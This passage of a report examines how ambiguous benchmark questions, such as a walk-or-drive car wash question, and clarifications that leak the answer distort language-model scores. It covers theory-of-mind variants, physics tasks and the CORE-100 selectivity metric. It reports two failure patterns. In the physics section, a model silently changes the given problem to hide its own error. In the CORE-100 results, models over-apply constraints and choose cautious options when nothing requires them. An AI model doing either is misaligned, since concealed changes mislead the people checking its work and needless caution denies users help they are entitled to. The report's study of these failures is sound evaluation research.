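Models are unreliable judges of whether a question is complete, so people have to check it. For everyday questions, the simplest way is to give several people the question without the answer key and ask each for an answer and any assumptions they made. Li, Kim and Wang did something similar when they built their arithmetic problems. Annotators first solved each original problem, and the team discarded any that an annotator found ambiguous or answered differently from the key.

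The percentages in Opper's poll don't show what the people who chose walking had assumed. If they pictured the car already at the car wash, their answers are evidence that the question is open. If they noticed only the short distance, they made the same mistake as the models.

Specialist questions need expert reviewers, because other people do not know which conventions a specialist would take for granted. For CritPt and one other benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. This is useful because someone who has seen the intended answer may no longer notice that the question allows others. The disagreements among their PhD students are a good reason to use at least two reviewers. Reviewers should also check questions that the model got right, or the score will still include answers that were correct only because the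 model happened to choose the intended reading.

For a third check, the reviewer starts from the model's answer and lists every reading of the question that would make it right. If the answer is "walk", the car could already be at the car wash, someone else could be driving it there, or the user could be going ahead to see whether there is a line. The reviewer asks whether an ordinary reader would consider any of these without a hint. If so, the question needs repair. Huang and colleagues used a related test when they built their incomplete problems. They counted a problem as incomplete only if DeepSeek R1 gave at least two interpretations with possible solutions, and people then reviewed a sample.

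When the answer is a number, it helps to calculate it for each reading of the question. One textbook problem in Bralin and Rebello's 2025 study describes air at a gauge pressure of 103.0 kPa, meaning 103.0 kPa above atmospheric pressure. The air expands at constant temperature to "a pressure of 101.3 kPa", then cools at constant pressure to its original volume, and the task is to find the work it does. In four attempts, o3-mini took the second figure as the total pressure and got 5.6 kJ, which matches the answer key. In the fifth, it took that figure as another gauge pressure and got 1.8 J. Bralin and Rebello suggest that the wording may have caused this.

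But on the fifth reading, the air does about 239 J of work as it expands, and compressing it again takes 238 J, which leaves about 1.0 J. The model's answer was therefore wrong even under its own assumption, perhaps because it rounded two nearly equal numbers before subtracting. The reading is also doubtful, because only the first pressure is labeled as gauge and a physicist would probably recognize 101.3 kPa as normal atmospheric pressure. Clarifying the question could correct the reading, but it would not show whether the model could do the subtraction accurately.

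## Writing the clarification, and how much it gives away

If a question passes these checks and a model still gets it wrong, the next step is to write the missing assumption into the question. The wording needs care because a clarification can also give away part of the reasoning that the question should test, which is called *leakage*.

### Five levels of clarification

To answer the car wash question, a model has to work out that the car needs to be at the car wash and that walking would leave it behind. The table shows five ways to clarify the question, starting with the least helpful.

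| Type of clarification | Car wash example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer word | "Automatic car wash" instead of "car wash" | The car must be at the car wash, and walking would leave it behind |
| A stated fact | "My car is in the driveway at home." | The car must be at the car wash, and walking would leave it behind |
| A stated consequence | "The car has to be at the car wash for me to wash it." | Walking would leave the car behind |
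| A rewritten question | "Should I walk or drive to get my car from the driveway to the car wash 50 meters away?" | Walking does not move a car |
| A complete set-up | "The car and I are at home. The car has to get to the car wash. Walking moves only me, but driving moves us both." | Which option meets the stated requirement |

Adding "automatic" or saying that the car is in the driveway leaves all of the original reasoning to the model. Saying that the car has to be at the car wash still counts as a clarification, because it doesn't mention driving, but it supplies the requirement that most of the failed answers overlooked. From that level on, the question tests whether the model can choose a way to meet a stated requirement, not whether it can infer that requirement.

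Jo's two follow-ups show how much the level matters. One was a profile that stated a fact, that the car was in the driveway, and it corrected fewer than a third of the answers. The other was a leading challenge that came close to stating a consequence, and it reversed nearly every failure.

A single word can also give away the answer. "Drive-through car wash" describes the business more precisely than "car wash", but it repeats a word from the right answer, and a model might choose "drive" for that reason alone.

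One way to check for leakage is to show someone the added text and the answer options without the rest of the question. "The car has to be at the car wash. Walk or drive?" is easy to answer, but "My car is in the driveway at home. Walk or drive?" isn't, because it doesn't say where the person is going or why.

### Adding one phrase at a time

The best example of this kind of step-by-step clarification comes from research on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists test it in children with a container whose label doesn't match its contents. The child learns what is inside, then has to predict what someone who has never seen the container will expect to find.

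Michal Kosinski adapted the test for language models. In one of his stories, a container in a freezer holds ice cream but is labeled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to decide whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The answer is jam, because Anna has only the label to go by. GPT-4 got this kind of problem right 90% of the time.

In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so the answer should change to ice cream, but GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 usually still answered with what was on the label.

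Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step the models were missing. Their method, SCALPEL, adds or changes one phrase at a time, and each phrase tests a separate hypothesis:

- The model may not connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. One version therefore says "see-through", and another says that anyone can see inside the container.
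- The model may not infer that Anna looks at the container when she reads its label. Two versions say that she looks at it, either before or after reading.
- The model may not infer that Anna recognizes what she sees. Another version says that she looks at the container and "recognizes what is inside".

Pi and colleagues wrote each version for 14 stories and collected 20 answers per story, or 280 answers per version from each model. The last two rows of the table show follow-up tests they designed after seeing the main results.

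| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and "recognizes what is inside" | 54% | 90% |
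| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and "visualizes" what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

Guessing between the two foods would give 50%, so both models began with a strong preference for the label. Explaining transparency did not reduce it. *A ToM test popcorn or chocolate* reports that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 also answered "chocolate" in Ullman's own story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", even though the story describes the bag as "made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside". Claude 3 Opus answered correctly.

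GPT-4's score doubled when the text said that Anna looks at the container, but it stayed below 50%. The large jump came when the text said that she recognizes what is inside, a jump that occurred in almost all of the 14 stories.

The jump could also have come from the sentence's added length, since putting more words between the label and the answer might weaken the label's influence. To test this, Pi and colleagues used *control text*, an added clause of matching length and form that carries no relevant information. In this clause, Anna recognizes what the label says. GPT-4 scored only 27% with it, lower than the 40% it scored when Anna simply looked at the container, probably because the control text draws attention back to the label. The control is therefore not quite neutral and may underestimate the effect of the extra words.

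The "visualizes" version is a better comparison, because it differs from the successful one by a single verb. Pi and colleagues included it to check whether any mention of Anna's thoughts would help. It did help, but GPT-4 scored 34 points higher with "recognizes". Unlike visualizing something, recognizing it implies that it is there, so GPT-4 seems to have responded to the verb's meaning.

GPT-3.5 recovered much less. Its 54% is barely better than guessing, so the added phrase may have weakened its preference for the label without leading it to the right answer. OpenAI had retired that version of the model before the follow-up tests, so there are no control results for it.

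### Finding the missing step or supplying it

GPT-4 scored 90% with the clarification, so it could get from "Anna recognizes what is inside" to "Anna loves ice cream". Its original mistake must therefore have come earlier, when it had to work out what Anna knew. The task is meant to test whether a model can infer what someone knows from what she can see. The clarified question states what Anna knows, so the 90% is not a score on the original task.

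Pi and colleagues describe the added information in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They argue that changes such as the transparent container can add side demands that hide a model's theory of mind, and that SCALPEL can remove these demands. But they also write that inferring recognition from looking is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, in which case it isn't a side demand. Their results help to settle this, because the facts about the container, which are a side issue, made no difference, and a fact about Anna's mind helped most. Most of the recovery therefore came from supplying the inference the task was testing.

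The experiment also leaves it somewhat unclear where the reasoning failed. Once Anna recognizes what is inside, it no longer matters how she could see it, so the word "transparent" is unnecessary. GPT-4 may have failed to connect looking with recognizing, or to use the transparency at all. Saying that anyone can see inside didn't help by itself, but this could be because the story still didn't say that Anna looked. Pi and colleagues did not test a version with both statements, which would separate these possibilities.

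The original question may also have more than one reasonable answer. Pi and colleagues mention that people did relatively poorly on the transparent version too in a 2024 study by Strachan and others, but they did not give their own stories to human participants. Some readers may imagine that Anna glances at the label and is delighted before she notices the contents. The phrase "recognizes what is inside" rules out that reading, so part of the improvement could come from removing the ambiguity.

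Leakage is less of a concern when the model can already produce the added information. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested models on SimpleToM, a set of short stories with separate questions about a character's mental state and what the character will do. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the mental state raised its accuracy on behavior to 63.2%.

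The model could already identify the mental state, so the reminder probably helped it use that information. Saxena and colleagues are more cautious because recovery doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The remaining errors support their caution, since more than a third of the predictions were wrong even with the reminder. Predicting what someone will do therefore involves more than knowing what they know.

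### Newer models and transparent containers

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested later models on new stories based on Ullman's variations, because models may have learned the published ones. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude with thinking on got full marks for their answers and reasoning on two stories with a transparent container and a misleading label. Claude with thinking off got half marks, which could mean that it came close or that it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

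The same models struggled when the transparent container appeared in a different plot. De Haan's thesis, on which the paper builds, calls both variations "Transparent Access". In the second plot, someone puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. With an ordinary container, the first person would come back and look in the wrong place, but a transparent one lets them see where the object is. Claude and R1 scored zero on both stories of this kind, and GPT-5 got half marks.

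De Haan and colleagues suggest that the second task requires a mental picture of the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains the older failures in a similar way, arguing that models learn only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. But GPT-5, R1 and Claude could take transparency into account when the task involved a misleading label. GPT-5 also accepts images, so the claim that models learn only from language doesn't fit it well.

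Alternatively, the models may have learned to expect a false belief whenever someone moves an object while its owner is away. In a related story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it while he is out but leaves it in plain view. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues cite results from an earlier study that show the same tendency. On one set of stories, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort correctly answered 99.5% of the questions about false beliefs but only 28.5% of those about true beliefs. De Haan and colleagues considered this kind of explanation for the flower story and preferred their own. They had only two stories per variation, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

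The question about Adu may also be open, since he could walk over to the chest out of habit before looking around. A tester could add that Adu looks around the room as he comes in, which leaves the model to infer that he sees the flower. Adding that he notices the flower would give that inference away, as "recognizes what is inside" did for Anna.

A model's wrong answers can suggest which fact to add. In a study from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a character falsely believed that an object was in a blue container, and the containers had changed places. GPT-5 was almost always right. When GPT-4o was wrong, it often chose the container that now stood where the blue one had been, as if the character had remembered the position rather than the container. A useful clarification for GPT-4o would address that assumption. More detail about who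 saw the object move would probably not help.

### Rewriting the whole question

Adding one phrase at a time gives good control but is a lot of work. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) rewrote whole questions on a larger scale to measure how much vagueness hurts models that can process images, in *What Users Leave Unsaid*. Their test, HAERAE-Vision, has 653 questions that people posted with images on Korean websites. Many of the questions make little sense without the image. One person had taken down a hook and wanted to know how to remove "this". Another asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons".

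GPT-5.1 rewrote every question using web search, and three annotators checked the results against the images. The question about the hook became one about the metal fitting left after someone removes a white hook hanger from the ceiling. The question about dragons now named the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who assigns the quest.

Choi and colleagues scored each answer on up to five required points, with partial credit. They also ran a smaller test with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

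| Model | Korean, original | Korean, rewritten | English, original | English, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from vague questions rather than limits on what the models can do. But the rewrites also add information from the image. When Choi and colleagues built the test, they kept a question only if a model answered it clearly better with the image than without it. Their instructions for the rewrites then required each new question to be answerable without the image. A model that can't recognize the hanger in the photograph may therefore fail the original question but pass the rewrite, because the rewrite identifies the hanger. The improvement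 would look like an effect of clearer wording alone.

The instructions also allowed GPT-5.1 to use names implied by the "associated answer", and some of the scoring depends on names. For example, one person asked where to buy a replacement for a piece of trim that a dog had torn off, and identifying the trim as a wooden baseboard is one of the scoring points. A rewrite that replaced "this" with "wooden baseboard" would give that point away.

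Web search raised GPT-5's score by 7.6 points on the original questions but by only 2.2 points on the rewritten ones, which suggests that the rewrites added a good deal of information. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the rewrites already contained much of what a search would find. GPT-5.1 had used search to write them, which also weakens the finding that GPT-5 did better on the rewritten questions without search (57.6%) than on the originals with it (55.6%).

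GPT-5-Nano gained 21.7 points in Korean but only 3.2 in English. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Korean cultural knowledge, which small models often lack and the rewrites sometimes supply. This can't explain the whole Korean gain, because by their count only 23.7% of the Korean questions require such knowledge, and GPT-5-Nano would have had to gain about 92 points on those questions to produce it. The rest probably comes from a mix of clearer wording and help recognizing what is in the image.

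Some of the gain might have come from rewording alone. Choi and colleagues had removed questions that three earlier models answered well, which favors questions whose original wording happened to cause trouble. Testing a paraphrase that added no information would show how large this effect is. Giving models the rewritten questions without the images would help measure leakage. If a model still did better than it had on the original question with the image, the rewrite must have supplied something that the model had failed to get from the image.

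The rewrites also changed the kinds of errors that Choi and colleagues found when they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify the imperfect answers from six models. Errors in which a model referred to the wrong part of the image rose from 5.2% of imperfect answers to the original questions (about 165 cases) to 16.6% for the rewritten ones (about 470). In 87% of those 470 cases, the model had also failed the original question, but Claude had put that error in a different category, usually "lack of explicitness", which covers answers that leave out a required fact. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the rewrites made models worse at using images.

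Choi and colleagues call this unmasking. A model can answer a vague question in general terms, without referring to any specific part of the image. Once the question names an object, the model has to find it, and a mistake becomes visible. The classification may exaggerate the change, because naming the object also makes it easier for Claude to notice that the answer refers to the wrong one. Even so, a model that is wrong before and after a clarification may be wrong for a different reason each time, and recording only "no recovery" would hide this.

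### Supplying a complete set-up

In physics problems, a clarification can go further and give the model nearly everything except the calculation. A solver normally has to decide which objects matter, what limits their motion and which laws apply before calculating anything. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, tested how much accuracy a model loses at this stage. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same 400 problems each time and varied only the set-up supplied with each one.

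| Set-up given to the solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 72 of 400 (18.0%) |
| One that the solver wrote itself | 80 of 400 (20.0%) |
| One that a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Flash, wrote | 154 of 400 (38.5%) |

If a written plan were enough by itself, the solver's own set-ups should have helped much more than they did. The large gain came only when the content was better, so many of the solver's original failures must have begun before the calculation.

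This experiment shows where the work went wrong but provides little evidence about unstated assumptions. In Zhang and colleagues' format, a set-up includes the quantity to find, the constraints, the relevant laws and the equations that connect the variables. A solver that succeeds with all of this might have missed one constraint in the original problem or been unable to start it. When preparing set-ups as training data, Zhang and colleagues also gave the stronger model the reference solution, which increases the risk of leakage in set-ups written that way.

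A tester could find out what the solver lacked by supplying the set-up in stages, as SCALPEL does with phrases. The first version would add only the constraints, the next the laws, and the last the equations. If most of the improvement came with the constraints, unstated assumptions would be the likely problem. If it came with the equations, the solver probably couldn't turn the physics into mathematics.

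The solver also failed on 246 problems even with the better set-up. Some of those set-ups may have been wrong, and the solver may have ignored the set-up or miscalculated.

### When a model changes the problem

A clarification helps only if the model keeps to the text. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe cases of what they call *modeling drift*, in which a model reasons about a different situation from the one in the problem. The model may change a given quantity, invent a law or add an assumption, usually without saying so.

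In their main example, a spring launches a ball along a horizontal rail from A to B. The ball then travels down a quarter circle to O and enters an electric field. Because the rail is horizontal, A and B are at the same height:

h_A = h_B

The model instead wrote that B was higher than A by R, the radius of the quarter circle:

h_B − h_A = R

It used this in an energy equation and found that the square of the ball's speed at O was

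v_O² = −gR

This is impossible, since the square of a speed can't be negative. The model then set the electric field to zero, which removed the contradiction but changed the problem. It could instead have gone back and found its mistake about the rail.

Unlike the car wash question, this problem stated the fact that the model got wrong. Adding "A and B are at the same height" would spell out what "horizontal" implies, which might help if the model had overlooked that word. But the model could overlook the added sentence too. If the answer is still wrong after a clarification, the tester should check whether the model's working uses the added fact. If it doesn't, the wrong answer doesn't show that the model would fail when using that fact.

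Drift can also make a wrong answer look like the result of an unstated assumption. Someone who saw only the later part of the solution might conclude that the model assumed the field was zero because the problem was unclear. The full working shows that the model introduced this assumption to justify an earlier mistake.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce drift through training. They rewarded models for describing the problem correctly, for working that passed automatic physics checks, and for the right final answer. On PhysReason, a set of physics problems, this training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.0% to 47.9%, while the best alternative method brought it to 37.1%. The training beat that method by about 14 points on easy and medium problems but by only about 3 on difficult ones. They take this to mean that drift was the main obstacle on problems the model could otherwise solve.

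The improvement is only indirect evidence for that claim, because the training rewarded several things at once. The model scored 44.0% when Yang and colleagues left out the reward for checked working, and 45.3% when they left out the reward for describing the problem correctly. If drift were the main obstacle, removing the reward aimed most directly at it should have lowered the score more than removing the other. Yang and colleagues argue that checking the working also teaches a model to set problems up better, in which case the comparison can't separate the two effects.

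## Comparing versions with and without the assumption

Even when a clarification doesn't reveal the answer, comparing the answers before and after it doesn't show why they changed. Jo's profile of a user whose car was in the driveway corrected some answers, but other text about her and her car might have had the same effect. A second profile of the same length, without the car's location, would have tested that.

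Right answers also need checking, because a model may recommend driving for any errand. A tester can ask about an errand that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. If the model still recommends driving 50 meters, its right answer to the original question is weak evidence that it inferred that the car had to be at the car wash.

### Four versions of one question

Li and colleagues used four versions of each question to make both checks. In one example, about moving a couch, the short distance makes carrying it seem reasonable, but the hidden constraint is that the couch is too heavy.

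| Version | The couch example | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A couch, with no mention of its weight | Whether the model allows for the constraint unprompted |
| Constraint removed | A lamp instead of the couch | Whether the model stops allowing for it when nothing requires it |
| Constraint stated | An added clause: "the couch is far too heavy to carry" | Whether the model uses the constraint once the text supplies it |
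| Control text | An added clause with no bearing on the choice (the couch's color would do) | Whether any added clause changes the answer |

Comparing the couch with the lamp shows whether the model's choice depends on the constraint. Comparing the stated constraint with the control text shows how much of a recovery comes from the added clause's meaning. Pi and colleagues used the same kind of control when they added that Anna recognized what the label said.

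### Measuring selectivity

In each question, one option respects the constraint and the other is the tempting one. For the couch, the tempting option is to carry it. Let p_A be the chance that a model chooses the constraint-respecting option when the constraint applies, and p_R the chance that it chooses the same option after the edit has removed the constraint. *Selectivity* is the difference between them:

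S = p_A − p_R

A model that always follows the constraint has a selectivity of 1. A model that refuses to carry anything, whether couch or lamp, has a selectivity of 0, and so does a model that answers at random.

Li and colleagues also use a score called SBA, the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions. In the constraint-removed version the tempting option is correct, so accuracy there is 1 − p_R:

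SBA = [p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

The model that refuses to carry anything gets every original question right, but its SBA is only 0.5.

The difference between p_A and SBA therefore measures how much the original question alone flatters a model. It depends on two kinds of error. Let OA be the rate at which the model over-applies the constraint, by choosing the constraint-respecting option when nothing requires it, and UA the rate at which it under-applies the constraint, by choosing the tempting option when the constraint rules it out. Then OA = p_R and UA = 1 − p_A, so

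p_A − SBA = p_A − (1 + p_A − p_R) / 2

= [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2

= (OA − UA) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 has a p_A of 1.00, so it would look perfect if tested only on the original questions. Its p_R is 0.18, which gives it a selectivity of 0.82 and an SBA of 0.91. These two scores differ by 0.09, which is half its rate of over-applying constraints, because it never under-applied one.

SBA weights the two errors equally, although their consequences differ. Someone who tries to carry the couch will fail, while someone who arranges transport for a lamp only wastes effort. Equal weights make sense for testing whether a model used the constraint, but someone choosing an assistant might reasonably care more about the couch error.

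### From HOB to CORE-100

Li and colleagues first tried this comparison on a large scale in their Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as walking when the distance is short. HOB has 500 prompts in which a rule of thumb usually conflicts with one of five kinds of constraint:

- *Presence*: something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- *Capability*: the chosen means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
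- *Validity*: the situation rules the action out, like driving on a flat tire.
- *Scope*: the place doesn't offer the service, like tire repair at an ordinary gas station.
- *Procedure*: a step or a time limit gets in the way, like a store that has already closed.

Across 14 models, average accuracy was 84.2% on the original questions and 73.9% with the constraint removed. This suggests that some right answers came from a habit of choosing the more cautious option. An often-repeated HOB result is that no model got more than 75% of the prompts right on all ten attempts. That result combines both kinds of question with other variants, so it doesn't measure how well models respect constraints.

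HOB's constraint-removed questions often changed much more than the constraint, which weakens its comparison. One original question was about washing a car before a road trip, and its rewritten version was about picking up a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. The two versions in a pair also differed in length by about ten words on average. A model might therefore have answered them differently because of something other than the constraint.

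Across HOB, hints such as adding "at the car wash" after "get my car washed" raised the share of questions that models answered correctly every time by about 15 percentage points. The hints had a similar problem, because there was no control text to show how much of the gain came simply from adding words.

Li and colleagues then rebuilt the scenarios under stricter rules to make CORE-100, which has 100 scenarios, each in all four versions. The original and constraint-removed versions could differ in only one relevant fact and by at most two words in length. The clause stating the constraint could not recommend an action, and the control clause had to match it in length, grammar and position. The researchers also varied the order of the options so that a model couldn't do well by favoring the first.

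Twenty trained annotators answered the questions. Five rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five chose the same option in the original and at least four chose the other option when the constraint was removed. Two more annotators compared the pairs side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed.

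Of the 141 candidates, 100 were kept. Several of the rejected ones were open questions, like the earlier finance and physics examples. One depended on the false constraint that household bleach can't chlorinate a pool. Another depended on jewelry stores not replacing watch batteries, though many do. A third depended on the appointment rules for passports at post offices, which the annotators did not treat as common knowledge.

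The car wash scenario was among those that failed, even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues do not record which requirement it missed. One version may have seemed unnatural, or another may have failed the requirement for its answer, so the failure isn't evidence that the annotators thought walking was right.

These checks are stronger than those behind most of the questions discussed so far, but there were few annotators. The same people took part in all three rounds and saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated. An independent group might agree less often.

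### Ranking ten models

In July 2026, Li and colleagues put all 400 prompts to ten models, seven times each. The models had to choose one of two options, so a simple program could score the answers. The table shows S and SBA, calculated from the published accuracies. The scores in the annotators' row come from the ratings that Li and colleagues used to select the scenarios, so they are probably somewhat too high.

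| Model | p_A | p_R | S | SBA | Rank by p_A | Rank by SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 6 | 6 |
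| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 10 | 10 |
| Annotators | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | – | – |

Counting the constraint-removed questions moves Claude Opus 4.6 from first place to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. The top five are within about 0.04 of one another, a small gap on 100 scenarios, so their exact order matters less than the fact that all ten models over-applied constraints more often than they under-applied them. The original questions therefore overstated every model's performance.

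Going by its most frequent answer to each version, GPT-5.4 switched correctly in 63 scenarios, chose the constraint-respecting option both times in 29, and chose the tempting option both times in 8. It answered most of those 29 original questions correctly, but there was no sign that the constraint affected its choice. In some of them it may have noticed the constraint and had another reason for caution in the edited version, but a tester can't tell from the original answer.

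A cautious answer to an edited question isn't always a mistake. Annotators chose the constraint-respecting option about 10% of the time after the edit, perhaps because some people prefer caution. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was similar, at 12%, but Llama 4 Scout's was 39%, which is much harder to explain as a preference for caution.

The direction of a model's errors also depends on the test. GPT-OSS-120B appeared to under-apply constraints on HOB, where it got 70.6% of the original questions right and 87.2% of the constraint-removed ones. On CORE-100 the order reversed, with 87.4% right on the originals and 76.3% on the constraint-removed versions. CORE-100's smaller edits may explain this, since the edited questions still resemble the ones in which caution is correct, but the scoring also changed. It is therefore risky to conclude from one set of questions that the model ignores constraints.

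### The difficulty of presence constraints

The car wash question involves a presence constraint, the kind that models handle worst. On the original versions in CORE-100, the ten models' average p_A was 0.73 for presence constraints, 0.92 for capability constraints and nearly 1.00 for the other three kinds.

GPT-5.4 followed the constraint every time in the other four groups, but only 47% of the time when something had to be present. Llama 4 Scout followed it 28% of the time on these presence questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right.

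The models had lower selectivity on questions with presence constraints (0.54) than on questions with other kinds (0.72 to 0.78) because they missed the constraint when it applied. They didn't over-apply presence constraints more than other kinds, as their average p_R was 0.19, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the others.

CORE-100 has only 16 presence scenarios, and Li and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory. But average accuracy on HOB was also lowest for presence constraints, at 61.5%, compared with at least 81.7% for each of the others. Perhaps presence is harder because no single word in the question conflicts with the tempting answer. "Couch" suggests weight, and a closed store can't sell anything, but a car and a car wash seem normal together until the reader imagines arriving there on foot.

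### Changing the distance

If a model has worked out that the car must be at the car wash, it should recommend driving however short the trip is. Li and colleagues tested this on seven models that they could run on their own computers, by varying the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Instead of collecting written answers, they had each model's answer begin with "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

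s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter. If a model applied the constraint, its car wash scores would stay below zero at every distance, while its coffee shop scores would start above zero and fall as the distance grew.

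| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving for coffee | Same for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | None up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 meters away. This preference weakened gradually as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop. Every model leaned more toward driving to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so the purpose of the trip had an effect, but in most models it was too small to outweigh a short distance.

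GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to prefer driving throughout. At 10 meters, changing the destination from the coffee shop to the car wash lowered its score by 3.0. The same change lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 3.7 and Qwen3-4B's by 13.9, yet both still preferred walking. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because it had only a slight preference for walking to the coffee shop, not because the constraint had an unusually strong effect on it.

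The similar shapes of the curves are weaker evidence than they look. For each model, the correlation between the car wash and coffee shop scores was at least 0.80, but any two scores that fall with distance will correlate. In another test, Li and colleagues varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase home. The scores with and without the constraint again rose and fell together, but four of six models chose the constraint-respecting option at every distance. The comparison should therefore test whether the constraint keeps the score on the correct side of zero.

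The coffee shop also differs from the car wash in more than the constraint, so this comparison isn't as clean as the one between the couch and the lamp. The test measures the models' immediate preference, because they wrote no reasoning before the scored word. A model that reasons first might overcome that preference.

Li and colleagues found similar curves for two other errands, getting gas 50 meters away and replacing a flat tire at a shop 80 meters away. They count driving as correct in both. That is doubtful for the tire, because they themselves use driving on a flat tire as an example of an action that a situation rules out. Someone could take the wheel off and roll it 80 meters. A preference for walking to the tire shop should therefore count for much less than the same preference at the car wash.

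Li and colleagues also compared the influence of distance and purpose by replacing each phrase in turn. Changing the distance usually had the larger effect, but the ratio varied widely with the replacement. For GPT-OSS-20B, blanking out the distance had 1.3 times the effect of blanking out the purpose, while replacing the distance with "100km away from my home" had 14.7 times the effect of replacing the purpose with "buy a coffee". A hundred kilometers is an extreme change, and they use the ratios only as a rough ranking.

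### Stating the constraint

The other half of the four-version design measures recovery. Its main result is accuracy with the constraint stated minus accuracy with the control text. Li and colleagues left three scenarios out of this comparison because their added clauses fell short in the annotators' checks.

| Model | Original | Control text | Constraint stated | Stated minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
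| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.97 | +0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | +0.02 |

For the other four models, the difference was between −0.01 and +0.02. They could hardly improve, since each already got at least 98% of the original questions right.

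Stating the constraint removed more than four-fifths of the errors made by each of Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The control text changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02 for any model, so extra words can't explain the improvement. These models could evidently act on the constraint when it was stated but had trouble inferring it from the original text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, missed the constraint in about 6% of its original answers and still got 5% wrong when the question stated the constraint. These errors amount to only a handful of scenarios, but a small gain doesn't always mean that a model had no room to improve.

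As with Anna and the transparent container, part of this recovery comes from giving the model the inference. "The couch is far too heavy to carry" states a consequence rather than a neutral fact such as the couch's weight. So the result doesn't show whether Llama 4 Scout was unable to make the inference or could have made it but didn't.

A tester could strengthen the comparison by adding another version, with a clause of the same form but the opposite meaning, such as "the couch is light enough to carry". A model that understood this clause should be more willing to recommend carrying the couch. If the model became more cautious after both clauses, it would be reacting to the mention of weight.

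### When control text lowers accuracy

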